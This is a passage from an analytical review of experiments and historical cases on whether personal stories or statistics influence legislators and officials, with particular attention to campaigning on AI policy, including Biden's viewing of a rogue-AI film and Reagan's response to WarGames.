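A gap of 2.5 between S and D could come from politicians who ignored the complaint rate (an S of 2.5 and a D of zero) or from politicians who paid quite a lot of attention to it (an S of 4 and a D of 1.5).

Four groups, pairing each story with each complaint rate, would have separated the effect of the story from the effect of the rate. Cruz used only two because he expected few responses. But every participant in a four-group experiment helps to estimate both effects, so he could have measured each one about as precisely as he measured the gap between his two groups. Without a control group that read neither a story nor a statistic, we also can't tell whether the good story raised the rating, the bad one lowered it, or both.

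The size of the gap also depends on the story and statistic used. Jorge's two experiences are close to the best and worst a patient could report, while 20 per cent is a fairly ordinary figure. Cruz cites studies in which about 17 per cent of patients at Chile's municipal health services were dissatisfied, and politicians who knew this might not find 20 per cent alarming. They might also distrust the 1 per cent figure, because it came from the hospital and many unhappy patients never complain. The story also always came before the statistic, although Cruz points out that order usually matters little in such short texts.

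### Recall, headlines and a comparison with citizens

Cruz's second experiment tested memory. At the start of the survey, half the politicians read about a man called Juan who had complained about the tax service, and the other half read what percentage of its users complained. After some unrelated questions, they wrote down whatever they remembered. Coders who did not know which text each person had read gave 2 points for a specific memory, 1 for a vague one and 0 for nothing relevant.

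The story group's recall score averaged 0.79 and the statistic group's 0.59, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither group remembered much. The difference fits Graeber and colleagues' finding that people remember stories better, but Cruz tested recall within a single survey instead of the next day. He did not test whether the politicians who remembered Juan thought worse of the tax service.

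In the third experiment, the politicians chose one of two newspaper articles to read themselves, one about wildfires and the other about drought. One headline quoted people affected and the other described the problem in general terms, with the styles swapped between two groups of politicians. In one group 86 per cent chose drought, compared with 79 per cent in the other. The difference was in the direction Cruz had predicted, but it could easily be due to chance. Drought was so popular that the headline style had little room to affect the choice. Cruz writes that the result still suggests politicians ignore information about broader groups, but the difference is too uncertain to support that.

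To compare politicians with the public, Cruz gave the hospital experiment to 1,325 Chilean citizens, who responded in much the same way. Citizens rated the hospital with the bad story and few complaints 4.8, while politicians rated it 4.3. The two groups' ratings of the other version did not differ significantly. Education doesn't explain the politicians' lower rating, because citizens with higher education gave that hospital 5.0. The comparison therefore shows no sign that holding office makes people less swayed by a vivid anecdote. However, Cruz had not planned this comparison and could afford to repeat only one of his three experiments.

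He also cites a meta-analysis by the political scientist Kertzer, which suggests that researchers may have overestimated how much elites differ from the public. The two groups often hold different opinions but respond similarly to the same information, and some of those differences may come from age, education and gender rather than political office.

### A childcare story that failed with legislators

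Jorge's story influenced how politicians rated an imaginary hospital. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a story makes American state legislators support a policy and plan to act on it, which is closer to what advocates want to know. The researchers invited every state legislator for whom they had a working email address, 7,387 in all, and analysed responses from 623.

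The story follows Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who have just had their second baby and can't find affordable childcare that would let Alisha return to work. It then explains how state subsidies and incentives for childcare providers would help families like theirs. One group of legislators read this story, a second read an argument for the same policies without any characters, a third read the argument and a shortened story, and a control group read nothing.

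Afterwards the legislators rated their support for the policies and said how likely they were to discuss them with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff to prepare a brief. Few persuasion experiments ask about actions so close to a legislator's work, though Winett and colleagues recorded only what legislators said they would do.

The table compares legislators who read the full story with two other groups. Differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published figures, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

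| Outcome | Story against no message | Story against argument |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Intention to promote them | −0.23* | −0.15 |
| Beliefs in favour | −0.21 | −0.26* |
| Beliefs against | +0.26* | +0.30* |

Legislators who read about Alisha and Jason were less favourable to the policies on every outcome than those who read nothing. A shortened story combined with the argument did no better than the argument alone.

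The evidence that the story failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The published figures imply a confidence interval for policy support that runs from a fall of about 0.36 SD to a rise of 0.08 SD. The top of that range is well below the rise of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SD that the meta-analyses report for attitudes. The fall in intentions is barely statistically significant, and it is one of many comparisons.

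The researchers' rule for excluding responses also has a flaw. As planned before collecting the data, they removed legislators who had spent less than 20 seconds on a message. All 58 people removed must have come from the groups that received a message, because the control group had no message to read. If hurried readers support childcare more or less than careful readers do, removing them from only some groups could create a difference even if the messages had no effect. After the removals, the groups were similar in age, party and other recorded characteristics, which makes a large distortion less likely.

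The same messages had worked on the public in a separate experiment that autumn. The story raised Americans' support for the policies regardless of party, and it did better than the argument among people who were initially least likely to agree. Evidence for Action (2022), a messaging brief for advocates that covers both experiments, therefore says that policy stories have "both strengths and cautions". A campaigner who tested a story only on the public would have had good reason to send it to legislators, but it might have lost her some support there.

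Winett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Most legislatures had recently debated childcare, so many legislators already had a voting record to stay consistent with. Legislators also have to think about budgets and negotiations with colleagues. And because they use stories themselves to promote policies, they may read other people's stories sceptically. These are guesses, and one result counts slightly against the first. Members of health and education committees, who probably knew the subject best, did not respond differently from other legislators.

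### When politicians already have a side

Party mattered far more than any message. Republicans' support for the childcare policies was almost 3 points lower than Democrats' on a seven-point scale, while the story's estimated effect was about a quarter of a point. Fiscal liberals started at 6.4 out of 7, so they had little room to become more favourable. Fiscal conservatives started at about 3 and had plenty of room, but the story weakened belief in the benefits of childcare more among them than among liberals, and more among Republicans than among Democrats.

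This could be an example of motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it supports what they already think. Cruz cites several studies that find it among politicians, including experiments by Baekgaard and colleagues with 954 Danish politicians. Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians resist attempts to correct this bias more than the public does. Politicians often have to defend positions they have publicly committed to, so they may be well practised at finding faults in the other side's evidence.

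Motivated reasoning may explain why Jorge's story had such a large effect and Alisha and Jason's did not. No party has a position on the quality of an imaginary hospital, whereas American parties disagree about whether the state should pay for childcare. But the experiments also differ in country and in what the story was compared with, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, a story about an AI incident could lower a legislator's opinion of a company's safety practices without winning her support for a ban her party opposes. Stories would have more influence on AI questions that the parties haven't yet taken sides on, and there may be fewer of those after an election campaign.

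### A boy's weight and the location of supermarkets

Readers absorbed in a story are supposed to think of fewer counterarguments. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015), in *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, asked state legislators to write down their thoughts after reading a story, which makes it possible to count their counterarguments. The story was about food deserts, poor areas without a supermarket nearby. One version described Jason Footes, a real boy in Philadelphia who was trying to lose weight in a neighbourhood with little healthy food, and another described the city's children in general. Half of each group also saw a map of food deserts across the United States, and a control group read nothing.

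Legislators who read about Jason without seeing the map produced the most counterarguments, at 0.46 per person, compared with an average of about 0.2 in the other three groups. One legislator doubted that moving a supermarket would "fix Jason's problem", and another wrote that solutions begin at home. Reading about one person seems to have led legislators to consider what he should do differently, while the map showed that Jason's neighbourhood was one of many.

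A story about an engineer who ignores a warning from an AI system could have the same weakness. Legislators might conclude that the company should hire better engineers, when the campaigner wanted them to regulate the company. Adding evidence of how often such warnings occur might help. The experiment did not include a plain argument or a map without a story, so it can't show whether legislators argue against stories more than against other kinds of message.

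The effects on policy support were weaker. The table gives average support, on a scale from 1 to 5, for grants to help small grocers sell healthy food.

| Text | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Story about Jason | 3.10 | 3.35 |
| Story about the city's children | 3.61 | 3.34 |
| No message | 3.24 | – |

Niederdeppe and colleagues emphasise that the map made up for the weakness of the individual story, but about half of the pattern comes from the other row, where people who saw the map were less supportive. None of the four messages raised support significantly compared with no message. The pattern was weaker or absent for the other two policies.

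The researchers also report that counterarguments and other thoughts explain the messages' effects on support. This is hard to establish because they randomised the messages, not the thoughts. A legislator who already dislikes grocery subsidies will think of more objections and rate the policy lower.

### Story briefs and data briefs

Legislators and officials also receive policy briefs, short documents that summarise a problem and recommend a response. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (2024) describes a trial in which 331 elected local politicians each read one of four briefs on how zoning rules can reduce obesity. The standard brief summarised the evidence in plain language. A story brief contrasted two people in similar situations, one in an area zoned only for houses and the other in a mixed-use area. A third brief presented the risks with simple numbers and graphics,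 and the fourth combined these with the story.

About 42 per cent of the politicians said they were likely to use the brief they had read, and the proportion did not differ significantly between versions. However, 58.5 per cent of those who read the standard brief thought it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 31.7 per cent of those who read the story. This was one of seven ratings, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with seven comparisons.

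Readers of the story did not clearly report being more emotionally affected than other readers, so the story may have been weak. It described the daily lives of two people in differently zoned areas, which doesn't provide much of a plot. But professional researchers wrote the brief with help from communication experts, and an advocate with fewer resources could easily write a weaker story.

An earlier trial suggests that the best format depends on the reader's job. In 2009, researchers gave briefs about mammography screening to 291 state-level policymakers in six American states. Each brief centred on either a story or data, and used either state-level or local figures. Legislators said they were most likely to use the data brief with state figures, while legislative staff preferred the story brief with state figures. Executive-branch administrators showed no significant preference.

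Staff's preference for the story seems surprising, since they can rely on notes. They may have been thinking about what their employers could say in a speech. If so, aides find stories useful for persuading others, but we learn little about whether the story persuaded the aides themselves. The preferences also may not be reliable, because with three kinds of official and four briefs, only about 24 officials of each kind read each brief.

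Some trials change the argument along with the format, which makes it harder to compare stories with data. *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control* describes two briefs, "Saving Lives" and "Saving Dollars". The first included stories of young people affected by tobacco, and the second presented only costs and savings. If policymakers preferred one brief, the reason could be its format or whether they care more about lives or money. An AI campaigner who compares a story about extinction with a table of economic losses would have the same problem.

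### How officials weigh numbers

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) tested whether officials respond to the size of a programme's effect, which they would hardly do if they ignored statistics. The study ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random, with 1,713 employees and officials of American local governments. Participants saw tables describing evaluations of two programmes, for example to reduce evictions, under 15 headings such as results, cost and political support. They then said which programme, if either, they would recommend. Because each feature varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

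| Change in the description | Change in chance of recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 points |
| Lower instead of higher cost | 5.7 points |
| Existing processes can support the programme, instead of needing new ones | 5.4 points |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
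| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 points, could be chance |

These officials paid close attention to the size of an effect, unlike the donors in Vieira and colleagues' experiment. Seeing two programmes side by side probably helped, because a number is easier to judge when there is another to compare it with. Cruz's politicians saw a single complaint rate with no benchmark.

The same officials paid little attention to whether the numbers were reliable. They gave a large effect about the same weight whether it came from a randomised experiment or from a focus group, in which people discuss their experiences. They also rated research that found large effects as more trustworthy, even when its methods were no better. This matters for stories because a focus group is fairly close to a collection of anecdotes. An official who treats the two methods as equals may be willing to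 learn from a few people's experiences if they come with an impressive figure.

Wording also changed the results. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if they saw the effect as a percentage change rather than a change in percentage points or standard deviations. In the eviction example, the same fall could appear as half a standard deviation, 1.5 percentage points or 25 per cent.

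Officials may not be influenced by what they say they value. In the obesity trial, 92 per cent said data on their own area were important in deciding what to work on, while only 44 per cent said their personal interest was. Yet in Spohn and colleagues' experiment, where researchers had tested a programme made little difference. The questions differ, though, since an official might want local obesity figures without minding where researchers tested the remedy. Cruz also mentions research by Olsen in which personal experiences influenced citizens more than statistics did, even though the citizens claimed to prefer statistics.

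Officials did care whether a programme could work in their own setting. Spohn and colleagues cite earlier research, including a paper by Vivalt and Coville, which suggests that local relevance and similar considerations can matter as much as the rigour of the evidence. But when Spohn and colleagues used a language model to code almost 16,000 research documents, they found that fewer than 12 per cent mentioned political context and about 30 per cent mentioned costs. A campaigner could supply this missing information in a story, for instance by showing how a particular state agency carried out an AI inspection with its existing staff. That story would be much less exciting than one about a rogue AI, and none of these experiments tested whether it would be more useful.

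### Who answered, and what they had at stake

Most of the people whom researchers invited did not take part.

| Experiment | Invited | Analysed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | About 2,700 | About 300 | 11% |
| Winett and colleagues | 7,387 | 623 | 8.4% |
| Niederdeppe and colleagues | 7,331 | 496 | 6.8% |
| *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* | 7,950 | 331 | 4.2% |
| Spohn and colleagues | 227,721 | 1,713 | 0.8% |

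The mammography trial had a much higher response rate, at 35 per cent. The researchers randomised the people who responded, so a low response rate does not by itself spoil the comparison between groups, but it does make it risky to apply the results to everyone else. In the food desert experiment, Republicans made up 37 per cent of the sample but 54 per cent of state legislators. The invitation also said the survey was about obesity, which probably attracted legislators who already cared about it. A survey on AI risk would probably attract the few legislators who already have strong views on it.

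The officials missing from these samples are often the ones who matter most for AI. About 93 per cent of Cruz's sample were local politicians, and only 2.5 per cent of Spohn and colleagues' participants held elected office. In the childcare experiment, 21 per cent of Maine's legislators took part but only 1.7 per cent (two people) of California's. California is home to several of the largest AI companies, and its laws affect them more directly than Maine's do. Researchers also find it hard to be sure who filled in a survey. Niederdeppe and colleagues removed 55 of the 551 people who completed the food desert experiment because they said they worked for a legislator. Other aides may have answered without saying so.

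None of the choices had consequences. A politician's rating of 4.3 did not affect any hospital, and officials who recommended an eviction programme for the fictional Cityville did not have to fund it. Cruz warns that his results may overstate the influence of stories, since real politicians usually have time to consult other sources before they decide. They would also have more reason to ask for the complaint rate at other hospitals if a career or budget were at stake.

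Surveys could also understate the effect of stories. A lobbyist may bring a constituent to a legislator's office to describe what happened to her, and the legislator can ask her questions and will remember that she votes in the district. Legislators read about the characters Alisha and Jason in an online questionnaire and typically spent under two minutes on the text. Niederdeppe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test messages delivered in person, although many advocates work that way.

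*Using narratives to impact health policy-making*, a systematic review, lists the lack of experiments in real-life settings as a gap in the evidence. Some of the actions in the childcare survey would be fairly easy to observe outside a questionnaire. Researchers could send legislators a story at work and record who replies or opens a link, as one team did with emails about AI, or check months later who had introduced a bill.

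## Field experiments on legislators

In late 2021, the offices of about 7,300 American state legislators received an email about AI as part of an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). The experiment avoids two weaknesses of the surveys, because it covered nearly every state legislator in the country instead of the few who volunteer, and it recorded what the offices did with the email during a working day.

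### Six emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff sent the emails together with a non-partisan think tank that works on AI. All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar in December 2021. They came in six versions, which differed in what they offered the reader and which side of AI they emphasised, as Schiff and Schiff explain in an article for the London School of Economics.

| What the email offered | Economic and geopolitical emphasis | Social and ethical emphasis |
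|---|---|---|
| A story | Growing competition between the US and China | The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error |
| Expert information | Neutral facts, with a fact sheet | Neutral facts, with a fact sheet |
| Background (control) | A description of the think tank, with a link to its website | A description of the think tank, with a link to its website |

The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the background emails. The economic and ethical versions did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

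This result looks more encouraging for storytellers than the survey experiments, where Winett and colleagues found that a story about childcare made legislators less keen to promote a policy. Both results could be right, since a story may get a busy office to look at an issue but do little to win its support.

### What a click can tell us

The 28 and 34 per cent are relative effects, so their importance depends on how many offices would have engaged anyway. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports another email trial from 2021, in which about 3 per cent of state legislators' offices clicked on a link to a policy brief. Suppose the background emails about AI had the same click rate, and the emails in each row of the table above went to a third of the offices. The stories would then have engaged about 25 extra offices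 nationwide, and the expert information about 20. If the starting rate was 10 per cent, the figures would be about 80 and 70.

Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories are just as effective as expert information, but it would be safer to say that they found no difference. If the background emails had engaged 10 per cent of offices, stories would have engaged 13.4 per cent and expert information 12.8 per cent. The confidence interval for that difference would run from 1.3 points in favour of expert information to 2.5 points in favour of stories. A 2.5-point difference is large compared with the 3.4 points that stories would have gained over the background emails, so one kind of email could be noticeably better than the other without the experiment detecting it.

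The background emails were also a weak comparison. They offered a description of an organisation that most legislators had probably never heard of, while the other emails offered something to read about AI. The comparison is therefore good evidence that offices respond to content, but it doesn't show whether the story form added anything. Someone may also click on a story just to find out how it ends. The researchers count both that click and attending a webinar as engagement, although a webinar takes far more of a legislator's time.

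We also don't know whether legislators or their staff clicked on the AI emails, because staff read much of a legislator's email. Purtle and colleagues report the same problem in their own trial. In the earlier trial of briefs on mammography, staff preferred a story, while legislators preferred data. If staff did most of the clicking on the AI emails, the results may overstate how much the stories appeal to legislators. Staff interest still has some value to a campaigner, since staff help decide what legislators see.

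The biggest limitation for AI risk is that neither story involved a catastrophe or an AI system escaping human control. One was about Robert Williams, a real person whom the police arrested because of a faulty match, and a legislator can imagine a rule that would have protected him. The other was about competition with China, which may be a narrative only in the broad sense and could easily persuade a legislator that American companies should build AI faster.

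Conditions have also changed since 2021. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage with the emails, perhaps because the subject was new to them. By 2026, AI policy was new to hardly any legislators. Legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Party may matter more now. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and uses a survey of 129 state legislators and debates over AI laws in three states to examine whether it will stay that way.

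In his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), Daniel Schiff writes that advocates can use stories to "influence legislators about AI policy". The experiment supports this only if "influence" means getting legislators' attention.

### Opening an email and talking in public

Purtle and colleagues' trial shows that getting legislators' attention can lead to little action. The researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators about child abuse, neglect and other harmful childhood experiences, and emailed most of them again two weeks later. The emails came in three versions, none of which told a story. One gave figures for the legislator's own state, including what child maltreatment costs its public services. Another gave the state figures without the costs, and the third gave only national figures.

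| Version | Opened first email | Opened second email | Clicked link in first | Clicked link in second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State figures with costs | 22.8% | 20.9% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| State figures only | 14.9% | 16.1% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| National figures | 18.5% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 2.1% |

More people opened the emails about costs, which Purtle and colleagues attribute to the words "economic impact" in the subject line. But recipients of these emails were no more likely to click through to the policy brief, so measuring only opens could have made the emails look successful. Every email offered a consultation with the lead researcher, but only 16 offices asked for one after the first email and 22 after the second.

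Even the difference in opening is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues randomised whole states so that legislators who work together would not compare different versions. But legislators in the same state tend to behave alike, so the experiment is closer to one on 50 states than one on 6,509 people. Once the researchers allowed for that, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The trial's results by party suggest that what legislators say they want may not predict what they respond to. In an earlier survey, state legislators said that economic evidence was extremely important, and Republicans were especially likely to say so. But in the trial, Democrats were more likely to open the first email if they were sent the version with costs (28.4 per cent) than the version with national figures (19.3 per cent), while the choice between these versions made practically no difference among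 Republicans.

Researchers can also study legislators' public statements, which have more at stake than a click because voters may read them. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) tested a programme called SCOPE during the Covid-19 pandemic. The programme helped academics write fact sheets on issues legislators were working on, and emailed the fact sheets to state legislators on health committees and their staff for almost a year. Legislators in the programme published 24 per cent more social media posts that used the language of research about Covid-19 than the control group did.

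Technical language, such as mentions of statistical methods, increased the most, by 67 per cent, while posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31 per cent. The fact sheets evidently gave legislators something to say, but Scott and colleagues did not measure bills or votes. Purtle and colleagues also tracked social media and found no overall effect on whether legislators mentioned their study's subject. Perhaps two emails were too few, or perhaps legislators wanted research more than usual during the pandemic.

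### Briefings that changed who sponsored a bill

The political scientist Adam Zelizer studied something much closer to a professional decision. His *Legislating while Learning* (2018) describes an experiment with 76 members of a state's lower chamber and 16 bills about military veterans. He does not name the state, but the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* says it is in the South.

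Each legislator met privately with a staffer from the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' issues. The staffer briefed the legislator on four of the 16 bills, chosen at random, and gave them a short printed report on each. One report was about students training to be military officers, who could lose two semesters of a public scholarship because their training courses counted towards a limit on credit hours. The report explained the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost, which was at least $200,000 a year. The staffer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

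This design produced 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without one. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 per cent of the others. The difference of 5.4 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.1 to 9.6 points and amounts to about 16 additional cosponsorships. Cosponsoring a bill is a real decision because the legislator publicly takes a position that voters and interest groups can hold against her, but it is a smaller commitment than drafting a bill and fighting for it.

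One bill provides some evidence that the briefings did more than remind legislators that a bill existed. It had a serious drafting error, which the staffer's briefings covered. The sponsor later corrected the error, and 93 per cent of the legislators who had not been briefed on the bill voted for it. Among those who had, support was 17 percentage points lower. A reminder alone should have raised support for this bill as well.

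That result depends on very few people. About 19 legislators would have heard about any one bill, so 17 points is roughly three of them, and Zelizer used a one-sided test. It is also a slightly awkward example of information working, because the sponsor had fixed the error before the vote. The legislators may have doubted the correction, or they may have remembered the flaw without learning that it had been fixed.

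This bill was so popular that it accounts for about half of all the cosponsorships in the experiment, which also obscures how well the briefings worked on the other 15 bills. The published percentages imply that, for those 15, briefings raised cosponsorship from roughly 3.5 to 10 per cent.

An advocate for AI regulation could not expect the same success. The staffer worked inside the legislature for a bipartisan group, and all 76 legislators agreed to a meeting. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so nobody was paid to give legislators competing information. Only one of the 16 bills received any votes against it, whereas AI bills have organised opponents.

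In an article on the same experiment, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer reports that the briefings persuaded only legislators who were already inclined to support a bill. Average support rose, but so did disagreement. A briefing on a bill to ban superintelligence could likewise win over sympathetic legislators who had been unsure of the details, without persuading opponents. That could help the bill gain sponsors, but it won't produce a majority if most members start out opposed.

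Research can also lead officials to adopt a policy. The economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors about research on sending taxpayers reminder letters, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. But a mayor can send the letters without winning a vote, and they bring in money, whereas restrictions on AI usually require a majority and have benefits that are much harder to see.

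Zelizer's and Hjort's experiments show that information can change decisions, at least on bills and policies that few people oppose, but neither tested a story. They are useful here mainly as a standard of evidence. A campaigner who claims that stories influence legislators should be able to cite a result like Zelizer's, and the email experiment does not provide one.

### Evidence for a position the office already holds

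Most of the legislators in Zelizer's study had no position on the bills when the staffer arrived. This may be unusual in Congress. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between strategic use of science, to support or defend a position the office has already taken, and substantive use, to work out a new one.

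The researchers interviewed 42 congressional staff and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers on year-long fellowships in congressional offices. *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, Faunalytics' summary of the study, reports that staff used science strategically 73 per cent of the time and substantively 19 per cent. Research in the 1980s had found about 17 per cent substantive use in congressional committees, so the low rate of substantive use seems to be long-standing.

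The fellows had advanced scientific training and reported fewer difficulties in using research but, more surprisingly, they used it strategically about as often as other staff, at 68 per cent. More than half said other considerations outweighed the science. Akerlof and colleagues attribute this to the structure and culture of Congress. If they are right, putting more AI experts in congressional offices would improve members' arguments but might not change their positions.

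This study did not include stories, but offices could easily use them in the same way, as Senator Sanders did with the Hugging Face episode. An aide who clicks on a story about AI may be looking for an anecdote to open a speech. This makes engagement even harder to interpret, because the offices most eager to read a story may be the ones that already agree with it. It also gives campaigners a more modest reason to tell stories, since a sponsor with a good one may recruit colleagues more easily.

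The 73 per cent may not apply directly to AI, because the staff worked on energy, natural resources and science, including some of the most polarised subjects in Congress, and the data are from 2017 to 2019. Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* suggests that researchers have a better chance of informing decisions on emerging technologies, before the parties have taken sides. But staff have other problems on such subjects. When an office was still forming its position, 94 per cent of staff said they lacked time, compared with 67 per cent when it already had one, and they found it harder to get information and to know whom to ask. A short story might help an aide in that situation, but so would a clear one-page summary from someone she trusts.

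### A story against a briefing on the same bill

None of these experiments gave some legislators a story about an AI bill and others a plain briefing on it, and then recorded who supported the bill. Zelizer's method could be adapted to do this:

1. Researchers choose several pending AI bills and a messenger whom both parties will agree to meet, such as a caucus staffer.
2. They prepare two briefings of equal length on each bill. For a bill on AI incidents, one might follow an engineer at Hugging Face from the first strange log entry to the discovery of the intruders. The other would give the same facts without characters or plot. Both would end with the same account of what the bill requires and costs.
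3. They randomly assign legislators to hear the story, the plain briefing, or a briefing on an unrelated subject.
4. They record cosponsorships and votes until the end of the session. These are public, so nobody has to answer a questionnaire.

Cosponsorship would have to be the main outcome. Only six of the 16 bills Zelizer studied reached a vote of the full chamber, and five of those passed unanimously, so he could learn very little from votes.

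Recruiting enough legislators would be a serious obstacle, because the difference between a story and a plain briefing is likely to be smaller than the difference between a briefing and nothing. Suppose plain briefings again led to 13.5 per cent cosponsorship and stories to 16.2 per cent, a gap half as large as the one Zelizer found. Researchers would need about 2,700 pairs of a legislator and a bill in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If every legislator heard stories about two bills and plain briefings on two others, that would take about 1,360 legislators, or 18 chambers with as many participants as Zelizer's. There would be enough bills, since states averaged 28 AI bills each in 2026.

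But giving the same legislator both kinds of briefing creates another problem if a briefing on one bill affects her view of the others. Zelizer had to assume that it did not, and he found little sign that it did. Scholarships and veterans' other concerns are fairly separate, but a frightening story about a rogue AI could make a legislator more favourable to every AI bill, including those she heard about in a plain briefing. The two kinds of briefing would then seem equally effective.

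The researchers could give each legislator only one briefing, on one bill, but they would then need about 5,400 legislators to compare stories with plain briefings, nearly three-quarters of all state legislators. They could instead give each legislator briefings on several bills with very different subjects, such as facial recognition and children's use of chatbots. This would be more practical, but only one or two of the bills would be about catastrophic risk, where stories are most controversial.

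Zelizer reports in his dissertation that the effects of briefings spread between legislators. The Niskanen Center page describes research by someone else in which legislators followed the votes of allies who had joined a relevant committee. If a legislator repeats a story to a colleague in the control group, the experiment will underestimate the story's effect. This could be a larger problem for stories than for statistics, because people remember stories better and can retell them without notes.

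The most informative addition would be a bill with a known defect, like the one Zelizer came across by accident. Both briefings would mention the defect once, in the same words. If the legislators who heard the plain briefing did not sign and those who heard the story did, the story would have won support by making its listeners worse at judging the bill. A campaigner might be satisfied with the extra signatures, but someone who wanted AI laws that work would have reason to prefer the plain briefing.

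## Films and scenarios in government decisions about AI

No experiment has compared a story with a plain briefing on the same AI bill. People who think stories change government policy therefore rely on individual cases, such as a president who watched a film about a rogue AI and later signed an order on AI safety. A single case has no control group, but the order of events and the participants' own words can still make a claim of influence more or less believable. Four questions help:

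1. Did the official see or read the story before the decision, and before most of the work behind it?
2. Did the decision change course afterwards, compared with earlier drafts, plans or speeches?
3. Do participants or records name the story as a reason?
4. Would other causes have produced the same decision anyway?

A story can't have caused a decision if the official came across it only after deciding. Other evidence is less conclusive, because a minister may forget what influenced her or prefer not to admit it, and a film may have hastened a decision that was coming anyway.

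### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and set out guidance on labelling AI-generated content. He had earlier watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

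Other outlets gave the film a much larger role. Hagy and Jones wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (Fortune, 2023) that the film had helped inspire the order. According to the AV Club's headline, Biden had apparently started to take AI seriously after seeing it. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Drezner traced six such headlines to the Associated Press report and found that none of the articles added information about the order.

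The original report describes months of meetings. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and campaigners himself. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Drezner suspects that the fakes affected Biden more than the film did, and that the film affected Reed more.

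The evidence establishes only that Biden saw the film before he signed the order. The film opened on 12 July, and Hagy and Jones say it is unclear when he watched it, so the order may have been largely written by then. Nobody has identified a provision that the White House added or strengthened afterwards. The guidance on labelling deals with the kind of fakes Biden had seen, whereas the Entity, the AI in the film, sinks submarines. Reed's sentence implies that Biden was already worried. The administration had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from the big technology companies and published an outline for an "AI Bill of Rights", so it was moving towards regulation independently of the film.

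The film may still have had a small effect. Biden's last meeting on the order was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that included a mass shooting and a war. He may have been more willing to stay because he had recently watched a film in which an AI kills a submarine crew. To find out whether the film changed the order itself, a historian would want to compare drafts from shortly before and after the screening.

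### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

Ronald Reagan also watched a film at Camp David about a dangerous computer, and his actions afterwards are much better documented. He saw *WarGames* on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager looking for video games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war.

According to *Dark Territory* (2016), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan recounted the plot a few days later at a White House meeting attended by members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. A review followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

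The president saw the film before he asked the question that prompted an inquiry, and witnesses heard him connect the two. This evidence doesn't rule out other causes. Specialists had warned about break-ins to government computers since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. The specialists might eventually have got their directive without the film, although they had already waited about 16 years.

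The film mattered, whether or not Reagan believed it, because it led him to ask Vessey a question that Vessey could check. If Vessey had reported that the computers were secure, the matter would probably have ended there. Officials do much the same thing when they use a scenario to test current plans. Nothing in Reed's account suggests that Biden asked anyone whether the Entity could exist.

The second Reagan case is more famous and less convincing. In October 1983 Reagan saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, several weeks before about 100 million Americans watched it on ABC. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The entry is strong evidence that the film affected him emotionally, because he wrote it at the time. But he also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war, which was already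 his policy. American missiles began arriving in West Germany in November, as planned.

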